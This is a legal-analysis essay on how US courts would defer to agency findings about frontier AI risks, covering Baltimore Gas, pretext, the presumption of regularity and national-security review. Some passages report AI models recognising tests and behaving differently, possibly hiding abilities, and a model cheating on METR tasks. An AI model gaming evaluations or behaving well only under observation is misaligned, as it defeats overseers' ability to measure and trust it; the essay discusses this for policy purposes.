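The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged the table for about a decade. The Commission's first version, in 1974, contained no figure for long-term storage because staff believed that engineers would solve the problem. In 1976 the appeals court in Washington rejected that part of the rule because it found the Commission's procedures inadequate. The Supreme Court reversed in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), holding that judges generally cannot require more procedure than the statutes do. By 1979 the Commission had adopted a final version that kept the assumption but acknowledged the uncertainty. The appeals court struck the rule down again in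 1982, this time because the uncertainty could never influence the decision to license any particular plant.

The Supreme Court reversed again, by 8 votes to 0. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion examined the Commission's work in detail. The record held more than 1,100 pages of written testimony, 1,200 pages of oral hearings and three staff studies. The Commission had identified the main danger as water entering the repository through a geological fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion and carrying the waste out. In a footnote, the Court recorded the staff's estimates that a meteor large enough to damage the repository would hit any given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years, and that a fault would break through one possible site once in 25 billion years. The staff had also modelled the effects of water getting in and found them insignificant.

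O'Connor then noted that the Commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose, to inform licensing decisions, and that separate programmes would choose the site and the technology. The assumption was also one entry in a table that the Commission had made cautious overall. For example, the table assumed that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed, an overestimate that could offset any optimism about what happened afterwards. Finally, the Commission was making predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science". When a court examines that kind of determination, as opposed to simple findings of fact, it "must generally be at its most deferential".

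Courts have good reasons to defer to agencies' forecasts. A judge can check a finding about the past against documents and witnesses, but there is no outcome against which to check a forecast about nuclear waste over thousands of years, so she would have to choose between experts without the training to do so. How much risk to accept when the answer is unknown is also a policy choice, and Justice O'Connor wrote that such choices about nuclear power belong to Congress, the agencies, the state legislatures and ultimately the public.

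Lawyers often quote the "most deferential" sentence from *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* without the rest of the opinion. The case concerned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would not escape into the environment. No party seriously disputed that the probabilities favoured zero release, so the justices never had to test a contested forecast. Two commissioners disliked the assumption but accepted that its purpose was limited and that the table containing it was cautious overall, and Justice O'Connor found their views significant. An order that stops a frontier model lacks comparable limits, because it is the final decision about that model and no cautious estimates elsewhere offset a mistake.

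The Commission's optimism about finding a site has not been borne out. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit vacated a later Commission rule on nuclear waste, partly because the Commission had not examined the effects of never securing a permanent repository. The D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the replacement rule, which did examine that possibility, but observed that there was still "not even a prospective site" for a repository. In *Baltimore Gas* the Supreme Court had deferred to a forecast based on the evidence of 1979, and the Commission could not rely on that deference indefinitely.

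### Recent cases on both sides

Courts still use the *Baltimore Gas* passage. Syfert, a website that tracks citations, lists 106 decisions that cite it, including a March 2026 ruling by a federal trial court in Washington. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Supreme Court extended the idea to disputes between experts. The Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam in Oregon when two new documents suggested that the dam might harm fish and muddy the river more than the Corps had predicted. Opponents wanted a new environmental study. The Corps's specialists reviewed the documents, consulted outside experts and concluded that the information was not significant enough to require one. The Court unanimously upheld that conclusion, holding that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a judge finds the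 other side more persuasive.

*Marsh* is probably the most useful precedent for an AI agency whose scientists disagree with the developer's. It also requires the agency to take a hard look at any new test results the developer submits after the order and decide whether they matter, but the agency need not start again each time.

*FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) helps agencies that have little data. The Federal Communications Commission had relaxed its limits on owning several media outlets in one market, predicting from sparse evidence that this would probably not harm ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the decision because the agency had asked the public for better data, received almost none and made a reasonable prediction from what it had. The Court added that the APA does not generally require agencies to run their own studies. An AI agency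 could therefore rely on tests by outside organisations if it explained why it trusted them.

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), decided the day before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court suspended a single federal plan to cut ozone-forming pollution that drifted from 23 states into others. The EPA had set the required cuts by finding the point at which further spending would achieve little extra reduction. Courts then temporarily blocked the EPA's rejection of many of those states' own plans, which removed these states from the federal plan. Commenters had warned that this might happen and asked whether the cuts would still make sense with fewer states. The Court held, 5 to 4, that the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in dissent that the EPA's method relied on national data for each industry and did not depend on how many states took part.

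*Ohio* was only an emergency order, but Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2025), in *Federal Administrative Law*, note that the Court has rarely, if ever, reached a final decision that differs from its emergency one. In a case about AI, a developer might comment that the agency tested an early version of the model, and that the release version refuses most of the same requests. Even if the agency has a good answer, leaving it out of its decision would give the developer a strong argument under *Ohio* for suspending the agency's order.

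In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court largely sided with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had refused to let companies sell flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes. The companies argued that the FDA had judged them by a stricter standard of evidence than it had told them to expect. The Court applied the rule that an agency changing its policy must show that it knows it is doing so, give good reasons and consider whether people have relied heavily on the old policy. The justices unanimously found that the FDA's decisions were sufficiently consistent with its earlier guidance on scientific evidence, which had not promised to accept any particular kind of study. They sent back the question of whether the FDA's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans had been a harmless mistake.

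AI testing methods change quickly, so developers are likely to make the same complaint. If an agency tells developers that written biology tests will be enough, then blocks a model a year later because it had no laboratory trial, the developer can invoke the rule. An agency that has promised only to consider the best evidence available has more freedom to change its testing requirements.

*Seven County* (2025) is the clearest recent support for deference. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a basin in Utah after producing an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The appeals court found that the study paid too little attention to drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that courts should not micromanage an agency's choices about the depth and breadth of its inquiry so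 long as those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Citing *Baltimore Gas*, he wrote that courts must be most deferential when an agency makes speculative assessments or predictive or scientific judgments.

However, NEPA only requires agencies to study effects, so the railway board could have approved the line whatever the study found. Under an AI statute, an agency would usually have to find a danger before it could issue an order. A developer could argue that a judge should review that finding more closely because the agency's power depends on it. Courts have not settled how far the language of *Seven County* applies beyond environmental studies, although Kavanaugh presented the point about predictions as ordinary administrative law.

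### Should AI findings receive the *Baltimore Gas* treatment?

An agency defending a forecast about a frontier model would have to establish four premises:

1. The agency is expert in the subject.
2. The question is a prediction at the edge of science, not a simple finding of fact.
3. Congress gave that question to the agency.
4. The agency disclosed the uncertainty and explained why it reached its conclusion anyway.

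If all four conditions hold, the agency can claim the strongest deference that courts give. Otherwise, courts still apply ordinary deferential review.

Developers will first attack the premise that the regulator has the expertise to justify deference. A developer trained the model, can inspect its internal workings and usually has more staff and computing power than any government tester. CAISI's small budget widens the gap. At the National Academies workshop, Andrew Rosenberg, a former fisheries regulator, asked how judges would make decisions if agencies lost their experts.

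The agency can reply that deference depends on whether it knows more than the judge, not the company. Nuclear operators know their own plants better than the Commission does, and drug companies run most of the trials that the FDA assesses. A government tester can also compare models from several developers, and it has no revenue at stake in the result. This seems a good answer, but only if experts did the analysis. In *State Farm* the Supreme Court warned that expertise without strict requirements for explanation can become "a monster which rules with no practical limits on its discretion". Under *Marsh* the agency relies on its own qualified experts, so a court should not defer to an order on the strength of their expertise if the order cites no staff analysis or overrides one without reasons.

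Whether the question is predictive depends on how the agency frames it. The number of recruits who completed a task is a simple finding of fact, while whether the model will help somebody make a weapon after release is a forecast. The developer can object that AI evaluation is too immature to support such a forecast. Nuclear engineers could use geological records to estimate how often faults occur, but nobody has shown how a score on a written biology task relates to the chance of an attack. On this view, the field has not reached the frontiers of science, because it does not yet have reliable measurements to extrapolate from.

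The agency's best reply is that a judge should not decide the question herself when the science is immature, because she would have no better method. Congress may also want an agency to act before the science settles. The objection still has force against precise claims. An agency can defend a rough forecast, such as that its tests show a serious possibility of harm, but if it reports a 12% annual chance of catastrophe, it would need to show how it reached that number.

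If courts defer most to science, agencies may be tempted to describe policy choices as scientific findings. Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar, called this the "science charade" in a 1995 article on toxic chemicals. A judge can guard against it by asking which parts of a decision came from test results and which from a view about acceptable risk. George Gray, a former EPA official, asked for much the same separation at the workshop. Courts should defer on both parts, but the agency has to justify its view of acceptable risk by the statute's purposes rather than by test data.

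Delegation is the weakest part of the case for deference under current federal law, because no statute asks an agency to decide whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Supreme Court declined to defer to the Attorney General's view that doctors could not prescribe drugs for assisted suicide, partly because Congress had given medical judgments to a different official. A developer could make a similar argument against deferring to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose expertise is in export controls and which leaves model testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). BIS could reply that it may adopt another agency's findings as its own, which would help if the record contained a written CAISI finding. A new AI statute that named the expert body would remove most of the difficulty.

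Some AI models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which makes the requirement to disclose uncertainty hard to meet. The Commission did not have this problem with rock salt. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's outputs sometimes included remarks that it might be in a test. If such a model behaves well only under observation, the agency's results may be wrong by an amount that nobody can estimate and that the agency therefore cannot disclose.

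The agency can at least disclose the problem and test for it. Testers can compare a model's behaviour in realistic and obviously artificial settings. Anthropic's researchers also suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test and checked whether the model then behaved worse. The agency can also explain which way an error would probably run. If a model hides its abilities, a finding that it is safe becomes unreliable, but a finding that it gave useful help with a pathogen is little affected. Evidence about a model's intentions is harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a simulation may break rules there that it would follow elsewhere. An agency that clears a model because it behaved well in tests would therefore need to give the court more explanation on this point than an agency that restricts a model for a capability it has demonstrated.

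### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

In June 2026 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published three estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower if those runs count as failures than if they count as successes.

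Suppose a statute let an agency impose extra safeguards on any model able to do dangerous work on its own, and the agency set the threshold at a time horizon of 8 hours. The agency could defend a finding that GPT-5.6 Sol passed the threshold, because all three estimates exceed 8 hours. It would still have to explain why success on METR's long tasks, many of them in software, indicates the danger the statute describes. A judge would probably defer to the agency's explanation if it was reasonable.

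If the threshold were 40 hours, the outcome would depend on how the tests were scored. The agency could not report only the 71-hour estimate, because the lowest estimate is below the threshold and omitting it would be a plain failure to consider an important aspect of the problem. The agency could argue that a model which finds an unintended route to a passing score has shown an ability that matters for cyberattacks. That argument is plausible for a danger that involves breaking through restrictions, but much weaker for one that requires the model to finish real work. The agency would also have to address METR's May 2026 warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A finding that the horizon had been measured at "more than 270 hours" would therefore probably fail, but a finding that tests could not rule out a horizon above 40 hours might survive if the statute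 allowed the agency to act on a possibility.

Likewise, an agency that wanted to clear the model could not rely on the 11.3-hour figure without explaining why cheating should count as failure. Whichever scoring method it chose, it would have to apply the same one to other developers' models or give a reason for the difference. It would help to publish the scoring rule before the test, because a developer would then find it much harder to claim that officials had picked the number they wanted.

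A narrower finding would be easier to defend than any of these estimates. The agency could find that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests often enough to change its measured ability more than twentyfold. The evidence directly supports that finding, which might justify an order for closer monitoring without any claim about the model's true time horizon.

### A biology trial with an uncertain answer

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial similar to the developer's larger study in the biological-weapon case. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience practical tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

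The researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The estimate can exceed 1 even though fewer people in the AI group finished every task, because it includes partial successes that the completion rate leaves out. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a reduction of about a quarter in the chance of success and an increase to more than two and a half times.

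A regulator could try to base several findings on the trial:

- *The models did not measurably help novices to complete the whole workflow.* This restates the main result, and a court would have no reason to disturb it.
- *The models give novices no help.* This goes too far, because nine successes among 153 people cannot exclude a substantial effect. An agency that ignored the upper end of the interval would be treating a lack of proof as proof of safety.
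- *The models probably give novices modest help with individual tasks.* The agency could defend this if it reported the whole interval and admitted that the researchers built the pooled estimate after the main comparison found no benefit.
- *The models make novices 40% more likely to produce a virus.* This would probably fail. The estimate concerns a typical task, and the only direct evidence about the whole workflow points slightly the other way.
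- *The risk is serious enough to stop a release.* The trial alone would be weak support. The agency would need a statute that allows action on a plausible risk, since the Benzene case of 1980 shows that some statutes require more, and it would need to explain why an increase near the upper end of the interval would matter in practice.

On this evidence, a court would probably uphold a decision to clear a mid-2025 model. It might also uphold a decision to require stricter biology filters, which would burden the developer less than a ban. Because courts defer to agencies, two agencies could read the trial in good faith, reach opposite conclusions about the need for safeguards and both win, as long as each acknowledged the evidence against its conclusion. A developer challenging either decision would have to show a gap in the agency's explanation rather than offer a better reading of the data.

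The hardest step would be applying the trial's results to a model released in late 2026. An agency might argue that newer models are much more capable, so the true effect must now be larger. A judge would probably treat that as a predictive judgment, but under *State Farm* the agency would still have to connect it to evidence. It could compare the old and new models on the same written tasks, or run a smaller laboratory study on the steps where the earlier participants failed. A developer relying on the trial would have the same problem, because a weak result for older models is poor evidence that newer ones are safe.

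## The presumption that officials acted properly

Under the presumption of regularity, a court that defers to an agency's reading of a biology trial assumes that officials considered the trial and acted because of it. Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, notes that the presumption covers an agency's process and stated reasons but not whether the decision was reasonable or lawful. In the biological-weapon case, a judge who applied it would accept that officials ran the forty-person study before they issued the order, that the record contains everything they considered, and that fear of a pathogen was their real reason. She would still have to decide whether the study supported the order.

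The presumption makes it easier for an agency to win deference, because a judge who accepts the agency's account of what it considered has fewer grounds for calling its reasoning arbitrary.

### From a patent sale to a Memphis park

During the First World War the US government seized German companies' chemical patents, and officials then sold them to the Chemical Foundation, which the American chemical industry had created. A later administration sued to reverse the sale, claiming that American companies had deceived the officials who approved it. The Supreme Court upheld the sale in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), ruling that courts must presume officials have done their duty properly unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. According to *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025), a study from the online law journal Just Security, the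 case is a strange foundation for the doctrine. The presumption worked against the government, and the justices never explained why they should presume the regularity of a process that the government itself called irregular.

In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The trial court let the agents' lawyers question him under oath about how he had reached his decision, including what he had read and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court said the trial court should never have allowed this, because courts do not let anyone question a judge in that way.

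*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) set the limits that courts still place on the presumption. Congress had barred federal money for roads through public parks if a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. The Secretary of Transportation approved a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis without explaining why no alternative would do, and the government later defended his decision with affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court agreed that he was entitled to the presumption but held that it did not shield his decision from a "thorough, probing, in-depth review". It sent the case back for review on the full record. Because the Secretary had made no formal findings, the trial court could require the officials involved to testify. If he had made findings at the time, the challengers would have needed a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour to question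 them.

### What a developer cannot see

A developer that sues an agency normally receives only the record that the agency has compiled, and the judge presumes that this record is complete. In an ordinary lawsuit, such as one against a rival for spreading false claims about the developer's model, each side must hand over relevant emails, and its managers may have to answer questions under oath. The developer could then find out who wrote what and when.

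Agencies usually leave internal drafts and emails between officials out of the record. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency doesn't even have to list the internal documents it withholds unless the challenger makes a substantial showing that something is wrong. If one official in the biological-weapon case emailed another to say that a competitor had complained about the model, the judge would probably never see the message.

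Kranz defends the presumption because agencies need to function without being perfect. An agency head can rely on staff to read thousands of pages of comments, and a small procedural slip does not give the other side access to every official's email.

### Evidence that can rebut the presumption

Courts have not settled how much evidence rebuts the presumption. *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity* (Gavoor and Platt, 2022) found that federal courts apply it in varying ways and that the Supreme Court has never described its contours.

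Evidence of bad faith often comes from officials' public statements that contradict the reason they gave the court. Kranz also counts unusual speed and objections or resignations by career staff as evidence. In *Stand Up for California! v. Department of the Interior*, a 2018 case about land for a casino, a federal judge found the presumption overcome because a rushed process and shifting explanations strongly suggested that officials had already made up their minds.

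Gaps in the record can also overcome the presumption. In *WildEarth Guardians v. U.S. Forest Service* (2010), the judge found it overcome after an environmental group used a public-records request to obtain documents that the agency had wrongly left out of its record. A judge can then order the agency to complete the record. She can also admit evidence that was never before the agency, or allow discovery, which means requests for documents, written questions and sworn interviews with officials.

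The *Chenery* rule against reasons supplied later applies even if nobody was dishonest. In the 1943 case, managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering the company's reorganisation. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. It said that earlier court decisions on managers' duties required this, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The SEC's lawyers also argued that its experience with reorganisations justified the order, but the Court would not consider a ground that the SEC itself had not given. The SEC issued essentially the same order again, this time relying on its experience, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947.

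Timing also mattered in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin wrote that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum. Officials had written it after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. Lin also found signs of pretext.

### The census question

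The leading case on pretext is the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. According to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, government experts predicted that the question would deter many immigrants from responding and lead to an undercount of about 6.5 million people. States, cities and immigrant groups sued.

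Three months after the announcement, Ross added a memorandum to the record, disclosing that he had been considering the question well before the Justice Department's request and had asked whether that department would support it. The trial judge then ordered the government to complete the record, which grew by more than 12,000 pages, and allowed the challengers to question officials. The Supreme Court blocked them from questioning Ross but let them question a senior Justice Department official.

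The new material showed that Ross had begun working to add the question about a week after he took office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His staff asked the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office to request the data, but neither did. They eventually went to the Attorney General, and the Justice Department's civil rights division sent a request that drew on Commerce's suggestions. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss a better way to get the data, the Justice Department declined to meet.

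Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion. Joined by four conservative justices, he held that the evidence supported adding the question. The Bureau had recommended using existing government records instead, but Roberts reasoned that each method had uncertainties and that Ross was entitled to choose between them. Joined by the four liberal justices, he then held that the decision could not stand because the voting-rights explanation, the only reason Ross had given, seemed to be "contrived". He wrote that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". The Court sent the matter back to the Commerce Department, and the administration dropped the question the following month.

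Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. Justice Alito wrote that judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were his real ones. They were concerned that almost any challenger could find an email suggesting another motive. Roberts partly addressed this concern by accepting that officials may have several reasons and need not state them all. The census case was unusual because the evidence suggested that the only reason Ross gave was not his real one.

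The same thing could happen with a frontier model. Suppose an official decides in her first week to block a model, then asks two testing bodies for a report that it is dangerous. Both refuse. A third agrees and bases its report on a draft from her office. The report might be good science, and a judge applying *Baltimore Gas* might accept its forecast. Under *Department of Commerce*, the judge could still set the order aside if the danger was not the official's real reason for it.

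### When a prior preference is acceptable

Roberts also wrote in the census case that officials may take office with policy preferences and ask their lawyers to find a legal basis for them. The Supreme Court applied that point in *Biden v. Texas* (2022). President Biden had campaigned against a programme that returned some asylum seekers to Mexico while they waited for their hearings. His Homeland Security Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, ended it in June 2021, and a trial judge in Texas found his explanation inadequate. Mayorkas reconsidered the decision and ended the programme again in October, with a much longer explanation.

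The appeals court treated the October decision as a defence of the June one and thought Mayorkas had not kept an open mind. The Supreme Court held, by 5 votes to 4, that the October decision was new and that judges had to review it on the reasons given for it. The Court did not hold Mayorkas's earlier wish to end the programme against him, because every administration has an agenda and the Court saw no serious mismatch between his decision and his reasons.

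A developer would therefore gain little by showing that the head of an AI agency had always wanted stricter controls on models with extensive biological knowledge. If the agency ran the forty-person study, considered the developer's objections and gave the study as its reason, her earlier speeches would not make the order pretextual. The agency could also reconsider after losing in court and reissue the order with fuller reasons. The case would be harder if an official had promised to stop one company's model whatever the tests found.

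### Counting the judges who no longer trust the government

Since January 2025, federal judges have questioned the government's word unusually often. Just Security collected examples, sorted them into three groups, and added new cases as they arose.

| What the judge found or suspected | Cases by 15 September 2025 | Cases by 20 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The government had not complied with a court order | 16 | 26 |
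| The government's information or statements were unreliable | over 35 | over 60 |
| The government's decision was arbitrary and capricious | 52 | 68 |

Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* counts 90 cases about unreliable statements as of March 2026. In one of them, the Education Department said it was laying off staff for efficiency. The judge compared this explanation with officials' public statements about closing the department and allowed limited discovery into the real reason.

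ProPublica, a news organisation, reviewed hundreds of cases in which judges had criticised Justice Department lawyers and found more than 40 that explicitly mentioned the presumption. About half came from districts, such as Washington, Maryland and Virginia, that hear many challenges to the administration and have many judges appointed by Democratic presidents. But some of the judges were Republican appointees, including Mary McElroy, a Trump appointee. She quashed a subpoena for a Rhode Island hospital's records on transgender children after finding that Justice Department lawyers had withheld information and misrepresented facts.

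These counts show that distrust is widespread, but not how often it affects the outcome, because nobody counted the cases in which judges accepted the government's account without comment. Just Security's 68 arbitrary-and-capricious rulings are weak evidence about the presumption, since honest officials can reason badly. Some of the rulings also did not last. An appeals panel vacated the first one on Just Security's list, a finding of probable cause for criminal contempt, although the full court later left the trial judge free to continue his inquiry.

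The Justice Department told ProPublica that it stands behind the professionalism and good faith of its lawyers. It also pointed out that a chief judge had overruled Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui, one of the government's sharpest critics, and accused him of editorialising from the bench. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Solicitor General John Sauer argued before the Supreme Court that courts have long presumed that presidents act properly and declined to probe their motives. He traced the practice to *Martin v. Mott* (1827), in which the justices accepted the president's judgment that the country faced invasion.

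Sauer's argument did not persuade the majority in *Cook*, which concerned the president's attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor for cause. Roberts repeated his line about naiveté and warned that any alleged misstep could otherwise become a pretext for removal. Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* treats this as approval of the lower courts' scepticism. It mentions another reading, that the Court set a high threshold for "cause" because of the Federal Reserve's special status and did not approve looking into a president's motives. The article prefers the first reading but argues that the Court rejected the presumption under both. However, the justices have repeatedly granted the administration emergency relief in cases where challengers alleged irregular conduct. A developer would be safer relying on the census case, which concerned an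 ordinary agency decision.

The lower-court rulings leave open whether the government's conduct in one case should count against it in another. In August 2025 Judge Paul Friedman suggested that the president may have forfeited the presumption altogether. That makes sense if the presumption rests on long experience of honest officials, because experience can change, but if it rests on the separation of powers, it should apply anew to each decision. The Supreme Court has not chosen between these explanations, but *Overton Park* focuses on the decision under review. A developer should therefore look for evidence about its own order before citing what officials did in immigration cases.

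### AI findings with no published record

The rules on records assume that an agency has written something down. In 2026 the US government often dealt with frontier developers by private letter, phone call or voluntary agreement. In May, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed a public web page about its agreements to test the three companies' models.

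Suppose a new safety statute allowed the biological-weapon order, and the agency issued it in a letter that gave no reasons. Under *Overton Park*, the judge could require officials to testify or to produce findings. A single sentence of explanation in the letter might be enough to prevent this. In *Camp v. Pitts*, a federal banking regulator had refused to license a new bank, explaining in a short letter that the area did not need one. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to permit review, and that if the reason could not be sustained, the trial court should send the matter back to the regulator rather than hold a trial. If the developer's case were sent back in this way, the developer would get a fuller explanation from the agency but probably no chance to question anyone.

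The report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns before the June letter about Fable 5 does not prove pretext, because officials can learn of a real danger from a competitor. The dates of the government's evaluation would be better evidence of motive. If testers had documented the jailbreak before June 12, Kessler's account that the order rested on an evaluation would be hard to rebut. An evaluation written afterwards would raise the *Chenery* problem and might support a claim of pretext. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, but this is weaker evidence because a real emergency would also call for speed.

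### The lawsuit over the "secret" review

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed that complaint in federal court in Washington on September 1, 2026. The group alleges that a "secret de facto regulatory regime" now decides which frontier models companies may release, when and to whom. In August it had asked four federal bodies, including BIS, for the text of the testing framework under Executive Order 14409, the participants' names, the terms of their participation and the programme's legal authority. It sued when they produced nothing, and sought a preliminary injunction because new models pass through the process every few weeks.

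The White House has said parts of the evaluation process need to stay secret and some tests could involve classified information, according to TechRadar. Protect Democracy replies that it is not seeking classified material. The executive order calls for a classified process to set the threshold at which a model is covered, but does not describe the framework for working with developers as classified. An official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

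The group brought its case under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, subject to exemptions. The judge decides de novo whether an exemption applies, and the agency must prove that it does. The presumption still has some influence, because courts usually presume that agencies' sworn descriptions of withheld documents are in good faith. The framework's text looks easiest to obtain, since the exemption for internal deliberations does not protect rules an agency has adopted and is applying. Companies' names and contract terms might fall under the exemption for confidential business information.

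Winning would give the public documents, but the judge would not rule on whether the review itself is lawful. Protect Democracy argues that "courts cannot review action they cannot identify", and disclosure could help a later challenger in the way it helped WildEarth Guardians. Whether a court could then review the government's actions would depend on what it had done:

- The framework is voluntary on its face, so a developer would need text, or a record of threats, showing that companies face consequences if they stay out.
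- In June the Commerce Department first restored access to Mythos 5 only for "trusted partners" that government agencies had chosen. Exclusion from that list had legal force while the licence requirement lasted, but the export control statute would have kept most APA claims out of court.
- Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. OpenAI would have little reason to challenge its own agreement, and an excluded customer would have to prove that the government, rather than OpenAI, had shut it out.

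An order from the president would be harder to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the APA. A developer could still raise constitutional claims or sue the officials who carried out the order.

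## National security findings and the two Anthropic rulings

Courts defer to the government more on national security than on almost any other subject. The Pentagon relied on this deference in 2026, when Anthropic challenged two findings that the company was a supply-chain risk. A trial judge in California and an appeals court in Washington reached opposite results in the dispute within a month of each other. The APA largely did not apply to the June export restriction, which cut off far more users.

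### Why judges defer most on security

The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy refused Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, a security clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints, but the Supreme Court held, 5 to 3, that the board could not review the substance of the refusal. Justice Blackmun wrote that deciding whom to trust with secrets is a "predictive judgment" about what a person might do, and that an outside body without expertise in protecting secrets cannot reasonably second-guess it.

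Judges give other reasons too. Much of the evidence is secret, and the Constitution makes the president responsible for defence.

*Egan* has limits. Blackmun wrote that courts hesitate to intervene in security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", and Congress has provided for court review of some security findings, including one of the two against Anthropic. Egan also sought access to the government's own secrets, whereas an order that stops a developer from selling to the public takes away something the developer could already do. *Egan* therefore fits a decision about military purchasing better than it fits the biological-weapon order.

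*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) shows how security justifications affect claims of pretext. President Trump had restricted entry from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities, and the challengers pointed to his campaign call for a ban on Muslims entering the country. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, considered such statements but upheld the restrictions because a legitimate security purpose could reasonably explain them. In the census case a year later, he asked whether an official's stated reason was the real one. A developer whose case involves security may face the *Hawaii* test, which is easier for the government because an order survives if an honest official could have made it. The developer can reply that *Hawaii* concerned the admission of foreigners, where courts have long been especially deferential.

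In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. Officials feared that China would make ByteDance hand over data on about 170 million American users. The companies objected that nobody had shown this had happened, but the Court found it reasonable to infer from substantial evidence that China might do so in future. However, the justices relied on the public evidence rather than the classified file, and Congress had made the judgment itself after years of investigation. Courts have less reason to defer to a finding that one official made in a few days.

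Judges who defer to the government on security must still review its claims. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted the government's view that even training terrorist groups in peaceful methods could help them commit violence. But it also said that security concerns do not justify "abdication of the judicial role", a phrase that Judge Lin quoted against the Pentagon.

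### What the government must still disclose

A company that cannot challenge a national security finding on the facts may still win on procedure. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell wind-farm projects it had bought in Oregon near a Navy training area. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that this bar did not block a Fifth Amendment due process claim. Without considering whether the wind farms threatened the Navy, the court ruled that Ralls was entitled to know of the official action, see the unclassified evidence behind it and have a chance to rebut that evidence.

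The D.C. Circuit applied similar rules on August 18, 2026, in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the ruling nine days later, the listing damaged Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts and financial assistance. That combination gave Hesai a right to due process under the "stigma-plus" test, which requires more than reputational damage. Unless the government can show a particular need for urgency, it must notify the company first, disclose the unclassified material and accept at least a written reply.

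In the biological-weapon case, the agency would ordinarily have to send the developer the forty-person study before issuing the order, though it could withhold classified details about the pathogen. If the developer planned to publish the model's weights the next morning, the agency could probably act first and hear objections afterwards. A developer that won on procedure might also gain little in the short term. The D.C. Circuit, for example, sent Hesai's case back to the Pentagon without cancelling the listing.

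### From a contract to two designations

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

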